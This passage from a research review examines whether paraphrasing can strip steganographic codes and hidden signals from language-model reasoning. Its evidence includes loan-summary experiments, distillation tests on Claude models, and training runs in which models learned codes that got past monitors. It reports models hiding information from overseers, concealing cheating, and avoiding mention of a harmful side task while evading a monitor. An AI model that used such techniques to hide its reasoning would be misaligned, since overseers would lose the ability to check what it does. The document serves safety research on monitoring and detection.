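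Neither prompt had much effect on the two semantic signals. One signal was that summaries of Welsh applicants included concerns about missing information, such as a credit history, that the application form had never asked for. The other was that summaries described a master's degree as a sign of ability in English applicants and of overqualification in Welsh applicants. A paraphraser instructed to preserve every claim has to preserve these claims too.

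Both paraphrasers were given only the summary. A paraphraser that was also given the application, similar to Roger and Greenblatt's context-aware prompt, could have dropped the remarks about credit history because nothing in the application supported them. A summary limited to income, expenses, loan size and years of work would have excluded opinions about a degree. Anwar and colleagues tested neither approach, and both would require someone to decide beforehand what a loan officer needs to know.

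These results are compatible with those of 2023, even though paraphrasing seemed to remove nearly everything then. A loan signal that survives perfectly carries one bit per summary, which is within the limit of 2 bits per answer that Roger and Greenblatt reported. Their encoders usually hid 4 to 30 bits, and a rewrite that changed any of them spoiled the message. The loan model had a single bit to convey and could express it in every heading or sentence. A low average rate is therefore reassuring about long messages but gives little reassurance about a decision with two possible outcomes.

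### What the aggressive paraphraser changed by mistake

To check whether paraphrasing degraded the content, Anwar and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of original and paraphrase for each signal and used the untrained model to compare them. By this measure, the mild paraphraser preserved the content in 97% of cases. The aggressive one degraded it in 16% of cases, and in 24% of the summaries with the "employment" or "job" signal.

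The examples include errors that would matter to a bank:

| Original | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Annual expenses of $18,742 | Monthly expenditures of $18,742 |
| Self-employed for 12 years | In the position for "a decade and a half" |
| Expenses exceed income, with both amounts given | Expenses exceed income, with no amounts |
| Full-time job | Permanent position |
| A section on the applicant's 16 years in one job | Section missing |

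The applicant in the first row earned $28,400 a year, so monthly expenses of $18,742 would add up to almost eight times their income. The same paraphrase correctly states that the applicant's yearly earnings exceed their costs by $9,658. A careful reader could therefore notice that something is wrong, but could not recover the missing section or amounts.

The 16% is a rough figure. The model that judged the pairs also marked down a paraphrase whose main fault was spelling out dollar amounts in words. But a model that confuses months with years when writing may also miss such mistakes when comparing texts.

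A second test measured how paraphrasing affected decisions. The researchers trained a new reader on summaries with no planted signal, then tested it on the original and paraphrased versions of 2,000 more. Since these contained no hidden message, any change in the reader's accuracy had to come from changes to the content.

| Summaries | All decisions correct | Acceptances correct | Rejections correct |
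|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Mild paraphrase | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressive paraphrase | 66% | 74% | 59% |

Overall accuracy fell by only three points, but the reader rejected only 59% of the loan applicants it should have turned down, compared with 67% before paraphrasing. According to Anwar and colleagues, the paraphraser tended to blur or drop exact figures, including the high expenses and shortfalls that were the main grounds for rejection.

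This damage is especially a problem for a monitor, which reads a text to find bad news. If the school's agent reports that it moved £4,900 to an unknown account in three payments, and the paraphraser shortens this to "several transfers", the reader loses the details that should have caused alarm. This test can show that one kind of error is more common than the other because it counts missed rejections and missed acceptances separately. An average quality score, such as the 8% loss on AlpacaEval, would not show this.

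Anwar and colleagues conclude that no paraphraser they tried both removed the signals and kept the content. This result also weakens tests that use paraphrasing to check whether a model's reasoning contains a code. However, they tried only two prompts on one mid-sized model. A stronger model might well change the wording just as thoroughly without turning years into months, but it would still preserve the semantic signals, probably more faithfully.

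### Paraphrasers that know what to look for

The warning in the aggressive prompt was general. A defender who suspects a particular signal can give more specific instructions.

Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that messages carried by patterns in how a model reasons, rather than by its choice of words, often survive an ordinary paraphrase. They then told the paraphraser which pattern carried the message and instructed it to flatten that pattern while preserving the rest of the meaning. They tested this on reasoning about GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Compared with an ordinary paraphrase, the informed one reduced the share of messages the receiver recovered in full from 99% to 41% for GPT-OSS-120B, from 92% to 20% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and from 89% to 20% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

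The messages averaged between four and five bits, so a receiver guessing at random would get roughly 5% of them right. A 20% success rate means that some information still got through. Paraphrasing raised the share of wrong bits for Qwen3.5 from about 2% to 35%. If errors are equally likely in both directions, this cuts the capacity from almost 4 bits per piece of reasoning to about 0.3. If the paraphraser sometimes removes the pattern but never adds it, the remaining capacity is closer to 0.7 bits, because the receiver can trust every instance that survives.

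This is the best result so far against a signal that isn't in the wording, but it depends on the defender knowing the signal. Zhou and May tested one pattern on one set of questions. A defender who didn't know the pattern would have to guess it or remove many patterns at once, which could also remove useful habits of reasoning, such as checking for mistakes. A model that stops checking its work, or whose checks no longer appear in the record, is not obviously safer.

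Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track a series of coin flips using code words, which made its reasoning hard for other models to interpret. They then trained a small paraphraser, with three billion weights, to rewrite this reasoning. They rewarded the paraphraser when an independent model could use the rewritten text about as well as the coded model could, and penalized it when the rewrite changed the coded model's answer. The paraphraser learned to replace the code words with plain "heads" and "tails". Another paraphraser, trained only to keep the answers correct, left the code in place.

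This is more useful for oversight than destroying the message, because a monitor can now read it. Nobody needs to know the code beforehand, but the method does require a task on which the code makes a measurable difference, and a suspect model that uses its own code while the paraphraser is being trained. The coin-flip code was also very simple, with two words for each side of the coin.

### Planted signals and signals that arise in training

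All these experiments use signals that researchers chose. There are reasons to expect signals that arise in training to be weaker, but also reasons to expect them to be harder to remove.

The researchers gave their codes advantages that a model might not have. Roger and Greenblatt point out that their programs could run long calculations between reading a question and choosing a word, while a model has only a fixed number of computing steps per token. The sender and receiver also agreed on the code and its secret settings in advance. Two copies of a model in different situations might struggle to settle on the same code, particularly if the developer keeps research on steganography out of their training data. The loan model learned each signal from about 2,000 clean examples, until the reader never made a mistake. Anwar and colleagues expect that a signal learned through trial and error could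 be noisier and less sharply defined, and so easier for a paraphraser to degrade.

The subject matter also gave the loan signals an advantage, because a loan summary can present almost any fact favorably or unfavorably, while a mathematical solution offers fewer such choices.

However, people can only hide messages in ways they can think of. A model that has trained for a long time on its own text might exploit irregularities of language that no researcher has noticed, and might spread a message over several at once. Each of the loan signals used a single feature, so a paraphraser that happened to change that feature could easily remove the signal.

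The most important difference is probably that the researchers who planted these signals mostly designed them before adding the paraphraser, so the signals were under no pressure to survive it. A model that trains or works behind a paraphraser, by contrast, gets feedback only on the paraphrased text, so any signal it learns will be one that survives paraphrasing. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found this difference between pairs of cooperating models. Paraphrasing cut the accuracy of an established signal from 98.8% to 45%, where guessing gives 25%, but three pairs that worked with a paraphraser from the start still reached 75% to 87.5%.

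## Tests of whether a model's reasoning survives paraphrasing

A developer who has just trained a reasoning model doesn't know whether its chain of thought contains a hidden code, or what such a code would look like. With no planted message to check for, the developer can only measure whether the model does worse at its tasks when the wording of its reasoning changes.

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly with its reasoning and 30% without it, so the reasoning is worth 60 percentage points. If the model still gets 90% right when it works from a paraphrase of the reasoning, the benefit came from something the paraphrase kept, presumably the steps that a person can read. If it gets only 60% right, half of the benefit disappeared along with the original wording. In general,

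share of the benefit lost = (A − A′) / (A − A₀)

where A is the accuracy with the original reasoning, A′ the accuracy with the paraphrase, and A₀ the accuracy with no reasoning at all.

### The 2023 test on short reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They thought a model might learn to put information into its punctuation or word choice if training rewarded correct answers but also favored short ones or discouraged some kinds of reasoning. They tested a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from grade-school science to algebra.

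The researchers had a language model paraphrase the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and each time the assistant continued from the paraphrase. The paraphraser wasn't given the question, so it was unlikely to add reasoning that led to the right answer. Paraphrasing only the complete reasoning would have been a weak test, because the last sentences nearly always state the answer and the assistant would have repeated it.

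Accuracy stayed close to its original level on almost all the question sets, and Lanham and colleagues concluded that the benefit of reasoning was unlikely to come from its wording. However, reasoning had hardly any benefit on most of the sets. It raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%, but it changed accuracy by less than 5 points on the other seven sets, and lowered it on one of them. The reasoning also averaged only about four sentences, which leaves little room for a code.

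### Training a fresh model on paraphrased reasoning

Newer reasoning models write much more. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever reasoning leads to correct answers, and this could strengthen a code as well. Fabien Roger's 2025 post on paraphrased reasoning, which also contains the discussion of substitution codes described earlier, tested an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, meaning a version saved partway through training. His procedure had four steps:

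1. Collect 10,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning in which the checkpoint reached the right answer.
2. Have an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them.
3. Take the base model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and train one copy to imitate the original reasoning and another to imitate the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on MATH, a set of competition problems.

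Both copies write their own reasoning in the final test, without a paraphraser. If the checkpoint relied on a code, the copy trained on the original text could learn it. The copy trained on paraphrases would lack the code, so it should score lower.

Roger instructed the paraphraser to use common formats, because the base model might imitate rare styles poorly. He also dropped the examples whose paraphrase was at least a quarter longer or shorter than the original, which were about 10% of the total.

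The two copies scored almost the same. Roger's later calculation from the results implies a difference of about 1.4 percentage points. Reasoning raised scores by more than 50 points, so paraphrasing removed less than 3% of the benefit.

Roger also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase the reasoning in separate chunks, using a slightly different prompt. The style varied more from chunk to chunk, which should disrupt a code more thoroughly but also makes the text harder to imitate. The copy trained on these chunks scored slightly worse than the one trained on ordinary paraphrases, though the comparison is inexact because he did not filter the chunked paraphrases by length. Four weaker base models scored much lower overall, but paraphrasing the training text again made little difference.

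On one of the weaker base models, Roger deleted words at random instead. Deleting 5% of the words lowered the score slightly and deleting 20% lowered it a lot, but the drop was about the same for original and paraphrased reasoning. If only the original had contained a fragile code, its score should have dropped more. Roger considered this evidence ambiguous because base models have trouble imitating badly damaged text. He also trained the same model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, and it did no better than when it answered immediately. The benefit of reasoning therefore did not come merely from having more tokens to compute with.

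The paraphrases were not very faithful in places. In one example, the checkpoint correctly gets −2 as the answer to a trigonometry problem and then decides to double-check. In the paraphrase, it declares the answer wrong before checking. The copy trained on paraphrases learned to do the same, often declaring its own steps wrong, but its score barely dropped.

### How much hidden reasoning a small difference allows

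Roger estimated the most that a code could have contributed. His impression was that the paraphrases broke at least a fifth of any link between wording and content. If breaking a fifth of the link lowered performance by 1.4 points, breaking all of it would lower performance by at most about 7 points, which is small next to the 50 points or more that the reasoning contributed. He added that a difference of about 5 points in a future model would worry him very much, because most of the reasoning might then be encoded.

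The 7 points are a rough estimate, not a strict limit, because the calculation rests on Roger's impression and assumes that the score falls in proportion to the damage. With a code that has built-in repetition, nearly every hidden bit would still get through and the score would hardly change. Roger mentioned a different complication, which is that a small part of the visible reasoning might produce most of the benefit. That would make the 50 points a poor basis for comparison.

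Roger's scores are also subject to chance, because they come from a sample of 1,500. If both copies were right about 80% of the time and their answers were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points. The true difference could then be a little over 4 points, which would raise the estimate from 7 to more than 20.

The test also covered only mathematics, and its generous length limit put little pressure on models to compress their reasoning into a code. Roger thought his results mostly ruled out one common worry, that even mild pressure to be brief would produce a lot of hidden reasoning because English is so inefficient. He agreed that repeating the experiment with tighter limits would be interesting.

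### Paraphrasing while the model is still reasoning

A more direct test would paraphrase each paragraph as the model writes it, so the model has to continue from the paraphrase. This tests the model itself instead of a newly trained copy, and removes a hidden intermediate result before the model can use it.

Roger tried this briefly and found the results hard to interpret. When he asked the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, its accuracy on MATH fell by 7% (unrelated to the 7-point estimate above). If an unfamiliar layout can lower accuracy that much, a lower score with paraphrased blocks is weak evidence that the model was using a code. It would be fairer to compare paraphrased blocks with blocks in the original words. Roger suggested first training the model to write in blocks so that the layout would no longer hurt its accuracy.

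Paraphrasing can also remove something useful that isn't hidden. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open reasoning models at five points, from about 10% to 90% of the way through their reasoning. They used 600 math problems that all nine models had solved, and smaller sets of science and logic problems. Another model paraphrased everything written so far, and the original model then finished the problem eight times. They compared 100 of the paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the meaning was the same.

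The models usually still found the right answer. But paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the six other changes the researchers tried, which included inserting a false mathematical statement and inserting an unrelated passage from Wikipedia.

This probably happened because the paraphraser removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". These appeared in 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning but in only 6.8% of the paraphrased sentences. The models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences. Seven of the nine models also wrote 22% to 62% less than before. The other two wrote far more, although one of them did so after every kind of change, not just paraphrasing.

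On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues also added the word "Wait" after the paraphrased text. When the interruption came early, this raised by 3 percentage points the share of problems that a model solved in most of its eight attempts. The gain was at most 0.6 points when the interruption was a correct step added by another model. Paraphrasing had therefore removed, in part, a prompt for the models to check their work, which is easier to restore than a code would be.

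These models did depend on the wording of their reasoning, but anyone could read what that wording meant. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence of encoded reasoning unless the paraphraser kept the model's expressions of doubt and its checks of its own work. But if the paraphraser is told to keep them, a model could use "wait" to signal something else.

### Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6

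Anthropic used Roger's procedure to assess Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The model's *System Card* (2026), a document describing its abilities and safety tests, has a section on ruling out encoded content in its reasoning. The reasoning looked like ordinary language, but Anthropic wanted to know whether it also carried information in details such as the choice between bulleted and numbered lists.

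Anthropic had a paraphraser built on Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite 11,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning from reinforcement learning, then trained the base model on either the originals or the paraphrases. The paraphraser used a new prompt because the one in Roger's 2025 study had more often repeated large chunks of the original. That repetition is a reason to take Roger's null result a little less seriously, since copied text keeps any hidden code it contains.

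Each copy answered the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, 16 times, giving 480 answers per copy. Anthropic describes the two copies' scores as very similar and concludes that most of the information the model uses on math tasks is likely human-understandable. If the copies were right about 80% of the time and the answers were independent, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be around 5 points, so a difference large enough to worry Roger could be hard to distinguish from chance.

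Because the procedure is expensive, Anthropic ran it on a version of the model from before training ended. Most of the reinforcement learning was already done, and the company expects that encoded reasoning would emerge gradually, if at all.

Encoded reasoning matters to Anthropic's wider safety case. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model rates the risk of catastrophic sabotage as very low but not negligible. One of its four main claims is that Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason opaquely and carry out complex long-term plans, which makes ambitious harmful actions very difficult under the company's monitoring. A test on competition mathematics supports only part of this claim. A model might reason openly about geometry, where it has nothing to hide, but less openly about how to avoid a monitor.

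A model can also leave its intentions out of the text, and paraphrasing can't reveal them because it only rewords what the model wrote. In one exercise in the system card, Anthropic instructed models to complete a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor.

According to Anwar and colleagues, as of April 2026 Anthropic was the only leading AI company that had publicly reported tests to rule out encoded reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of the same kind in the system card for Claude Mythos. Scores were again similar for the original and paraphrased reasoning.

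### Why either result can mislead

Anwar and colleagues argue that this is a poor way to test for encoded reasoning, whichever way the result comes out. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The test isolates a code only if the paraphraser removes every hidden signal and also keeps everything that is useful for the task.
2. If the signal is part of the meaning, no paraphraser can do both.
3. If the signal is in the wording, a paraphraser could do both in principle, but neither of the two they tried on loan summaries managed it.
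4. Equal scores may therefore mean that there was no code, or that the code survived and the second copy learned it too.
5. A lower score after paraphrasing may mean that the paraphraser removed a code, or that it damaged the content.

Training a new copy of the base model adds further possibilities.

| Result | Intended conclusion | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies score about the same | The model did not need a code | The code survived paraphrasing, or neither copy learned it |
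| The copy trained on paraphrases scores lower | The model relied on a code | The paraphraser damaged real reasoning, or the new style was harder to imitate |

The two copies might score the same because neither learned the code, even though the original model still uses it. A model might develop a code over a long period of reinforcement learning, and 10,000 examples might not be enough to teach it to the base model. A developer could check for this by comparing the copy trained on the original reasoning with the original model. If the copy does much worse, it did not learn everything the original model can do, and a code might be part of what it missed.

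Roger had acknowledged most of these problems in 2025. When a reader asked how he could distinguish a code that survived paraphrasing from one that never existed, he agreed that this was a concern. The loan summaries then demonstrated an actual failure. The milder of the two paraphrasers used a prompt adapted from Roger's, and it fully removed only one of six planted signals.

### What equal scores can still rule out

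The two ambiguities don't have equal force, because damage to the content normally makes the difference in scores larger. Let E be the number of points that a code contributes to the original model's score, r the share of that contribution that paraphrasing removes, l the share that the base model can learn from the original text, and D the loss from damaged content. In the simplest model, the difference between the two copies is

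G = r × l × E + D

If D is zero or more, then E can be at most G / (r × l). A small difference therefore limits both the damage and the removed part of the code. This doesn't hold if the paraphrase makes the reasoning easier to imitate, because D would then be negative and could cancel out the loss of a code.

For a difference of 1.4 points, as in Roger's study, the limit on E depends heavily on the other two numbers.

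| Share of the code's benefit removed by paraphrasing | Share the base model can learn | Most that the code could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 2.8 points |
| 20% | 100% | 7 points |
| 20% | 50% | 14 points |
| 5% | 100% | 28 points |
| 0% | any | no limit |

The best reply to Anwar and colleagues is that a paraphraser would probably damage the kind of code a developer should worry about in mathematics. The loan model had to convey only one bit, but a long hidden calculation must carry many intermediate results, so even a modest error rate adds up. A paraphraser that leaves a one-bit signal intact could still ruin such a calculation, which would lower the model's score. Anwar and colleagues accept that their results show only that paraphrasing can fail, not that it always will.

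This reply works when a model encodes a calculation in the wording, but not when it encodes one in the meaning, for instance in which method a solution tries first, because r could then be close to zero. Roger guessed that current models encode as little in the meaning as in the wording, but his experiment could not test this.

A positive control would be more informative than another null result. A developer could train a model to solve math problems with a known code, run its reasoning through the whole procedure, and see whether a difference appears. This would show whether the test can detect anything and would directly estimate r × l for that code, though not for codes that nobody has thought of. Neither Roger nor Anthropic reports such a control.

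Anwar and colleagues prefer to measure the steganographic gap, which is the difference between what a suspected receiver gains from a text and what an independent reader gains. On the loan summaries, this measure detected all six planted signals, with gaps of 27 to 52 percentage points. Two of those signals were hidden in the meaning of the text, and paraphrasing had barely affected them.

However, style can distort this method's results too. One of the largest gaps arose partly because the independent reader had learned from short, bulleted summaries and performed poorly on longer ones. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, and most of the gap disappeared. The researchers also had an advantage that a developer would lack, because they had trained the receiver to use the signal and knew which decision depended on it. The distillation test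 shares part of this weakness because its auditing task is, in effect, always the model's original task, so a message about something other than mathematics would not affect the result.

### Paraphrase invariance as a stricter standard

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, consider a much more demanding test in their paper on opaque serial depth. Opaque serial depth is roughly the longest chain of computing steps a model can take without passing through something a person can interpret, such as written words. A model that writes out its reasoning has to pass through words repeatedly, but this helps an overseer only if the words mean what they appear to mean.

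One test is to require paraphrase invariance, meaning that a model's performance and behavior stay about the same when a paraphraser rewrites all the reasoning so far after every step, or every few steps. The paraphraser could go beyond ordinary paraphrasing and try to scramble everything except what a person can understand. For example, if the reasoning contained a 20-digit number that did not follow from anything in the context, the paraphraser could replace it with another random number.

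Unlike Roger's main test, this one applies to the model the developer intends to use and covers its behavior as well as its score. A developer could spot-check a research assistant by running it with and without the paraphraser and comparing the results. If the assistant needs hidden reasoning to subtly sabotage many research papers, the results should sometimes differ noticeably. Spot checks could easily miss a model that used hidden reasoning only rarely, such as when trying to copy its own weights to an outside computer.

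The paraphraser has to rewrite the text often, or a model could finish its hidden steps between two rewrites. But frequent paraphrasing takes a lot of computation. A language model normally saves its computations on the text so far, and it has to redo them when that text changes. The paraphraser also has to generate each rewrite. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and the paraphraser rewrites everything so far after each 500, the paraphraser produces about 105,000 tokens in total. Sheffield and colleagues therefore expect developers to use such a system sparingly, perhaps for important security work or for a model that monitors others. Developers would sometimes read the original text too, since the paraphraser may remove a true and revealing remark that the model's reasoning did not need.

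Even complete invariance to paraphrasing would not prove that the text is honest. A model could use ordinary words with secret meanings, such as "good" for "bad", and a faithful paraphrase would preserve those meanings. Sheffield and colleagues think a model is unlikely to develop a sophisticated system of this kind by accident. But a developer could build one on purpose, by training a small model to turn arbitrary bits into sentences that survive paraphrasing. The reasoning would then pass the test even though its apparent content was unrelated to the computation.

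It is unclear how close current models come to this standard. Sheffield and colleagues cite the loss of accuracy that von Recum and colleagues found as evidence that models without special training fall somewhat short. The Claude Mythos result is more encouraging, but it came from copies of the base model trained on the paraphrases, not from a finished model whose reasoning was paraphrased as it worked. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that AI companies measure paraphrase invariance, but they leave it out of their main definition because they want developers to be able to apply that definition when choosing a design, before there is a model to test.

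## Training experiments with a paraphraser or monitor in place

Roger and Anthropic paraphrased reasoning that a model had already learned to write, so the model had no chance to adapt. A model can adapt if a developer paraphrases its reasoning during reinforcement learning. Some of its attempts at a task may happen to contain patterns of wording that help with a later step. If the paraphraser erases a pattern, the attempts that contain it score no better than the others, and the pattern stays rare. Patterns that survive paraphrasing lead to higher scores, so they become more common even if the model doesn't know about the paraphraser.

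### What pushes a model toward a code

According to Schulz, several ordinary features of training could favor coded reasoning. The most direct is a penalty from a monitor. Developers also have a motive to reward short reasoning because long reasoning is expensive, and the shortened reasoning may become too compressed for people to follow. Reasoning could also drift away from normal English because the reward depends on the answer and not on whether anyone can read the steps. Developers often limit drift by penalizing a model for departing too far from its earlier behavior. Schulz points out that this could make steganography more likely, because a change of meaning inside normal-looking sentences would avoid the penalty.

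Training on the answers can affect the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. A model that loses reward for mentioning cheating in its answers may stop mentioning it in its reasoning while continuing to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) also points out that if developers use a monitor to find loopholes, fix them and train again, the bad behavior that remains after several rounds will tend to be the kind the monitor misses.

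*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) offers mildly reassuring evidence on drift. It tested whether models still used the content of their reasoning or merely benefited from the extra tokens to compute with. The researchers replaced each piece of reasoning with others of similar length, written for different questions. The original answer became less likely for every model tested, so the content still mattered. However, the words could mean something different to the model than to a reader.

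### Separating the model that reasons from the model that answers

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed dividing the work between two models. As Schulz describes the design, it has four steps:

1. The first model reads the question and writes a chain of thought.
2. A paraphraser produces several versions of it.
3. The second model reads the question and one of those versions, and writes the answer.
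4. Training adjusts the first and second models according to the quality of the answer, and leaves the paraphraser unchanged.

When one model writes the reasoning and a second writes the answer, the developer can train the second to be tactful, or to leave out embarrassing details, without changing the weights of the first. With a paraphraser between them, a code in the reasoning would have to make sense to both models and survive the rewording. Plain language already meets both conditions, which gives it an advantage over any code.

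But because the two models train together, they could still develop a code. Freezing the second model would prevent it from learning one, though it would also make that model somewhat less capable. The paraphraser can disrupt what the first model passes to the second, but not the hidden steps in the first model's own reasoning, because the first model reads its original words as it works.

In 2024 comments on *Why Don't We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?*, Abram Demski called the idea a great experiment but doubted that it made sense as a safety method for deployed systems. (The "shoggoth" is the reasoning model and the "face" is the one that answers.) If the reasoning showed an open plan to deceive users, the developer couldn't train against it without teaching the model to hide it, and would have to either discard an expensive model or find an excuse to keep it. Demski expected companies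 to have strong financial reasons to keep it. The reasoning model would also have learned to think in ways that help a deceptive partner, and later training might only hide that skill.

These objections concern what a company would do with the evidence, and they don't make it worthless. In another comment, Demski compared the method to giving a child a diary and secretly reading it. The child might reveal some deceptions and conceal others, but the parent would still learn more than without the diary.

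Demski also argued that language models probably respond to patterns people can't see, much as they respond to adversarial suffixes, and that training on results would encourage any such pattern that helped. The paraphraser would therefore need to vary its wording enough to randomize everything except the content, and strange inputs must not be able to steer it.

In a related proposal, which Schulz credits to Caleb Biddulph, a frozen model takes over the reasoning at a random point. Only the last step before the handover contributes to the first model's training, so the first model improves by writing steps that a model with no knowledge of its habits can use.

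Paraphrasing messages between models can also make the models worse at their task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports a test in which ChatDev, a system of several cooperating agents, tried to write four computer games. Without paraphrasing, 15 of 40 attempts fully succeeded. The number fell to 4 with a plain paraphraser and 3 with one that knew the context, and both left some capacity for hidden messages. One game accounted for at least half of the drop, so its exact size is uncertain. The agents had not been trained with a paraphraser. Such training might teach them to write messages that survive rewriting, but this would help hidden messages as well as ordinary ones.

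### When to apply the paraphraser

A developer who keeps a single reasoning model still has to decide whether it should train with the paraphraser. Schulz discusses three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Argument for it | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase during training | Reasoning the paraphraser can't follow gets garbled and earns less reward, so the model keeps to language it can follow | Training can find a code that survives |
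| Paraphrase only at deployment | Codes from training have had no pressure to survive paraphrasing | Some may survive anyway, and the model has had no practice with rewritten reasoning |
| Train with one paraphraser, deploy with a very different one | A code fitted to the first may fail with the second | Both preserve the meaning, so a semantic signal can pass through both |

The first arrangement is best suited to preventing drift. The paraphraser would have to be able to translate any new private language, so a monitor could probably read it too. The arrangement is less suited to preventing steganography, because the paraphraser can process normal prose without difficulty even when it contains a hidden message.

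Adding the paraphraser only at deployment avoids teaching the model to get around it. Schulz thinks unchanged performance would then give some confidence that the deployed model isn't using encoded reasoning. But comparing performance with and without the paraphraser is as ambiguous as the earlier tests of finished reasoning. A drop could come only from losing habits such as writing "wait" before checking a step. Training with a paraphraser could have taught the model to perform well despite such harmless rewording, but it can also make the model's codes robust to paraphrasing.

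The third arrangement depends on how the two paraphrasers differ. If the first tends to write short sentences and the second long ones, a code based on sentence length might survive the first but not the second. Schulz hopes the arrangement will work if training without a paraphraser has already led to encoded reasoning.

### Codes and signals that training has produced

The most direct evidence against relying on a paraphraser during training comes from Mathew and colleagues (2024). According to Schulz, they tested many paraphrasers and found that, with enough training, two models could learn to communicate secretly despite the paraphrasing. Because the researchers trained the models to do this, the result shows that hidden messages can get past a paraphraser, but not how likely they are to develop when nobody is trying to produce them.

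A model penalized for using particular words can develop its own code to replace them. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on tasks where written reasoning helped a lot, then penalized words that the reasoning would normally need. On multiplication problems, the model switched to a different expression each time the researchers extended the list of forbidden words, even when the list had about 70 entries. On a task that required tracking a coin through a series of flips, it replaced "heads" and "tails" with arbitrary symbols.

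Skaf and colleagues then checked whether the model used these symbols. They started its reasoning with a symbol they had chosen, regardless of how the coin had landed. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With a neutral opening, accuracy stayed at 98%, so the model was using the symbols to work out its answer. In a third task, which penalized people's names, the model also learned to replace names that had never appeared in training.

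The monitor searched only for exact words, and the substitutions were simple enough for a person to work out. These experiments are better evidence of how penalties affect reasoning than of what a paraphraser would miss. A paraphraser might have replaced the symbols with plain words, or copied them as unfamiliar terms.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) found a subtler signal in the original version of the loan experiment described earlier. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to leave the applicant's nationality out of its summaries, and a monitor penalized mentions of it, but the reward for the later loan decision depended on the nationality. Across five training runs, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

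When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The tone of the text had conveyed this information. For a teacher who earned barely more than she spent, the Welsh version described her finances favorably, while the English version included a warning that she had very little to spare.

In this experiment, the rewriter itself leaked the information because the reward for the decision also trained the step that wrote the summary, favoring summaries that kept the fact they were supposed to remove. This is a good reason not to train the paraphraser on that reward, as in Kokotajlo's design, but that alone may not be enough. Farquhar and colleagues did not test a separate paraphraser, but in the later loan experiment, planted signals of this kind survived one almost intact.

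The monitor's penalty wasn't the main cause of the hidden signal. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will reason openly just because they never penalize the content of its reasoning.

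Even when the model reading the summary was frozen, a summarizer rewarded according to that model's decision learned to influence the decision through tone. A frozen model can't learn a new code, but it can already recognize praise and doubt in a summary.

Farquhar and colleagues' own remedy changed the reward instead of the text. Their method, MONA, trains each step only on how good that step looks to an overseer, so a summary isn't rewarded for the decision that follows. The model then scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality no longer affected its decisions. However, a model trained with MONA can't learn useful long-term strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good, and MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step.

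### Hidden messages are easier to learn than hidden reasoning

In most of these cases the model had to pass on something it already knew, such as an applicant's nationality, which is in the application and needs no calculation. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, from September 2026, compares this ability with undisguised reasoning in an unreadable format and with hidden reasoning, in which the model has to do a calculation inside text that seems to be about something else.

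In a typical test, the model answered an ordinary question while tracking a short series of values, such as whether a running total was odd or even, and recorded each value in small details of the answer's formatting. A monitor based on GPT-5-mini rated how suspicious the text looked. In the message-passing test, the researchers gave the model the values, so it only had to hide them.

The researchers tried prompting, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate finished examples. In the fine-tuning row, a model counts as having learned if it gets 95% of the hidden values right.

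| Method | Hidden message | Unreadable reasoning, not disguised | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting eight models with worked examples | Several were accurate and inconspicuous | GPT-5.5 improved on its score without written reasoning | No model improved on that score |
| Reinforcement learning on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Nearly perfect within about 100 steps | Nearly perfect almost immediately | 69% of values correct after 760 steps (chance is 50%) |
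| Supervised fine-tuning of six models | Learned in 300 to 2,100 steps | Learned within 200 steps | Learned in 900 to 10,200 steps in six of eleven tests, and not at all in the other five |

Where fine-tuning did teach models to hide their reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as teaching them to hide messages. When it failed, the models got the first value or two right, and the later ones were close to guesses. The researchers think the models worked out the first few values internally and then just wrote them down, which is the same as hiding a message. Real hidden reasoning requires a model to read the last value, calculate the next one, encode it and write a plausible answer, all at once. They suggest that this combination makes it hard, but they did not test that explanation.

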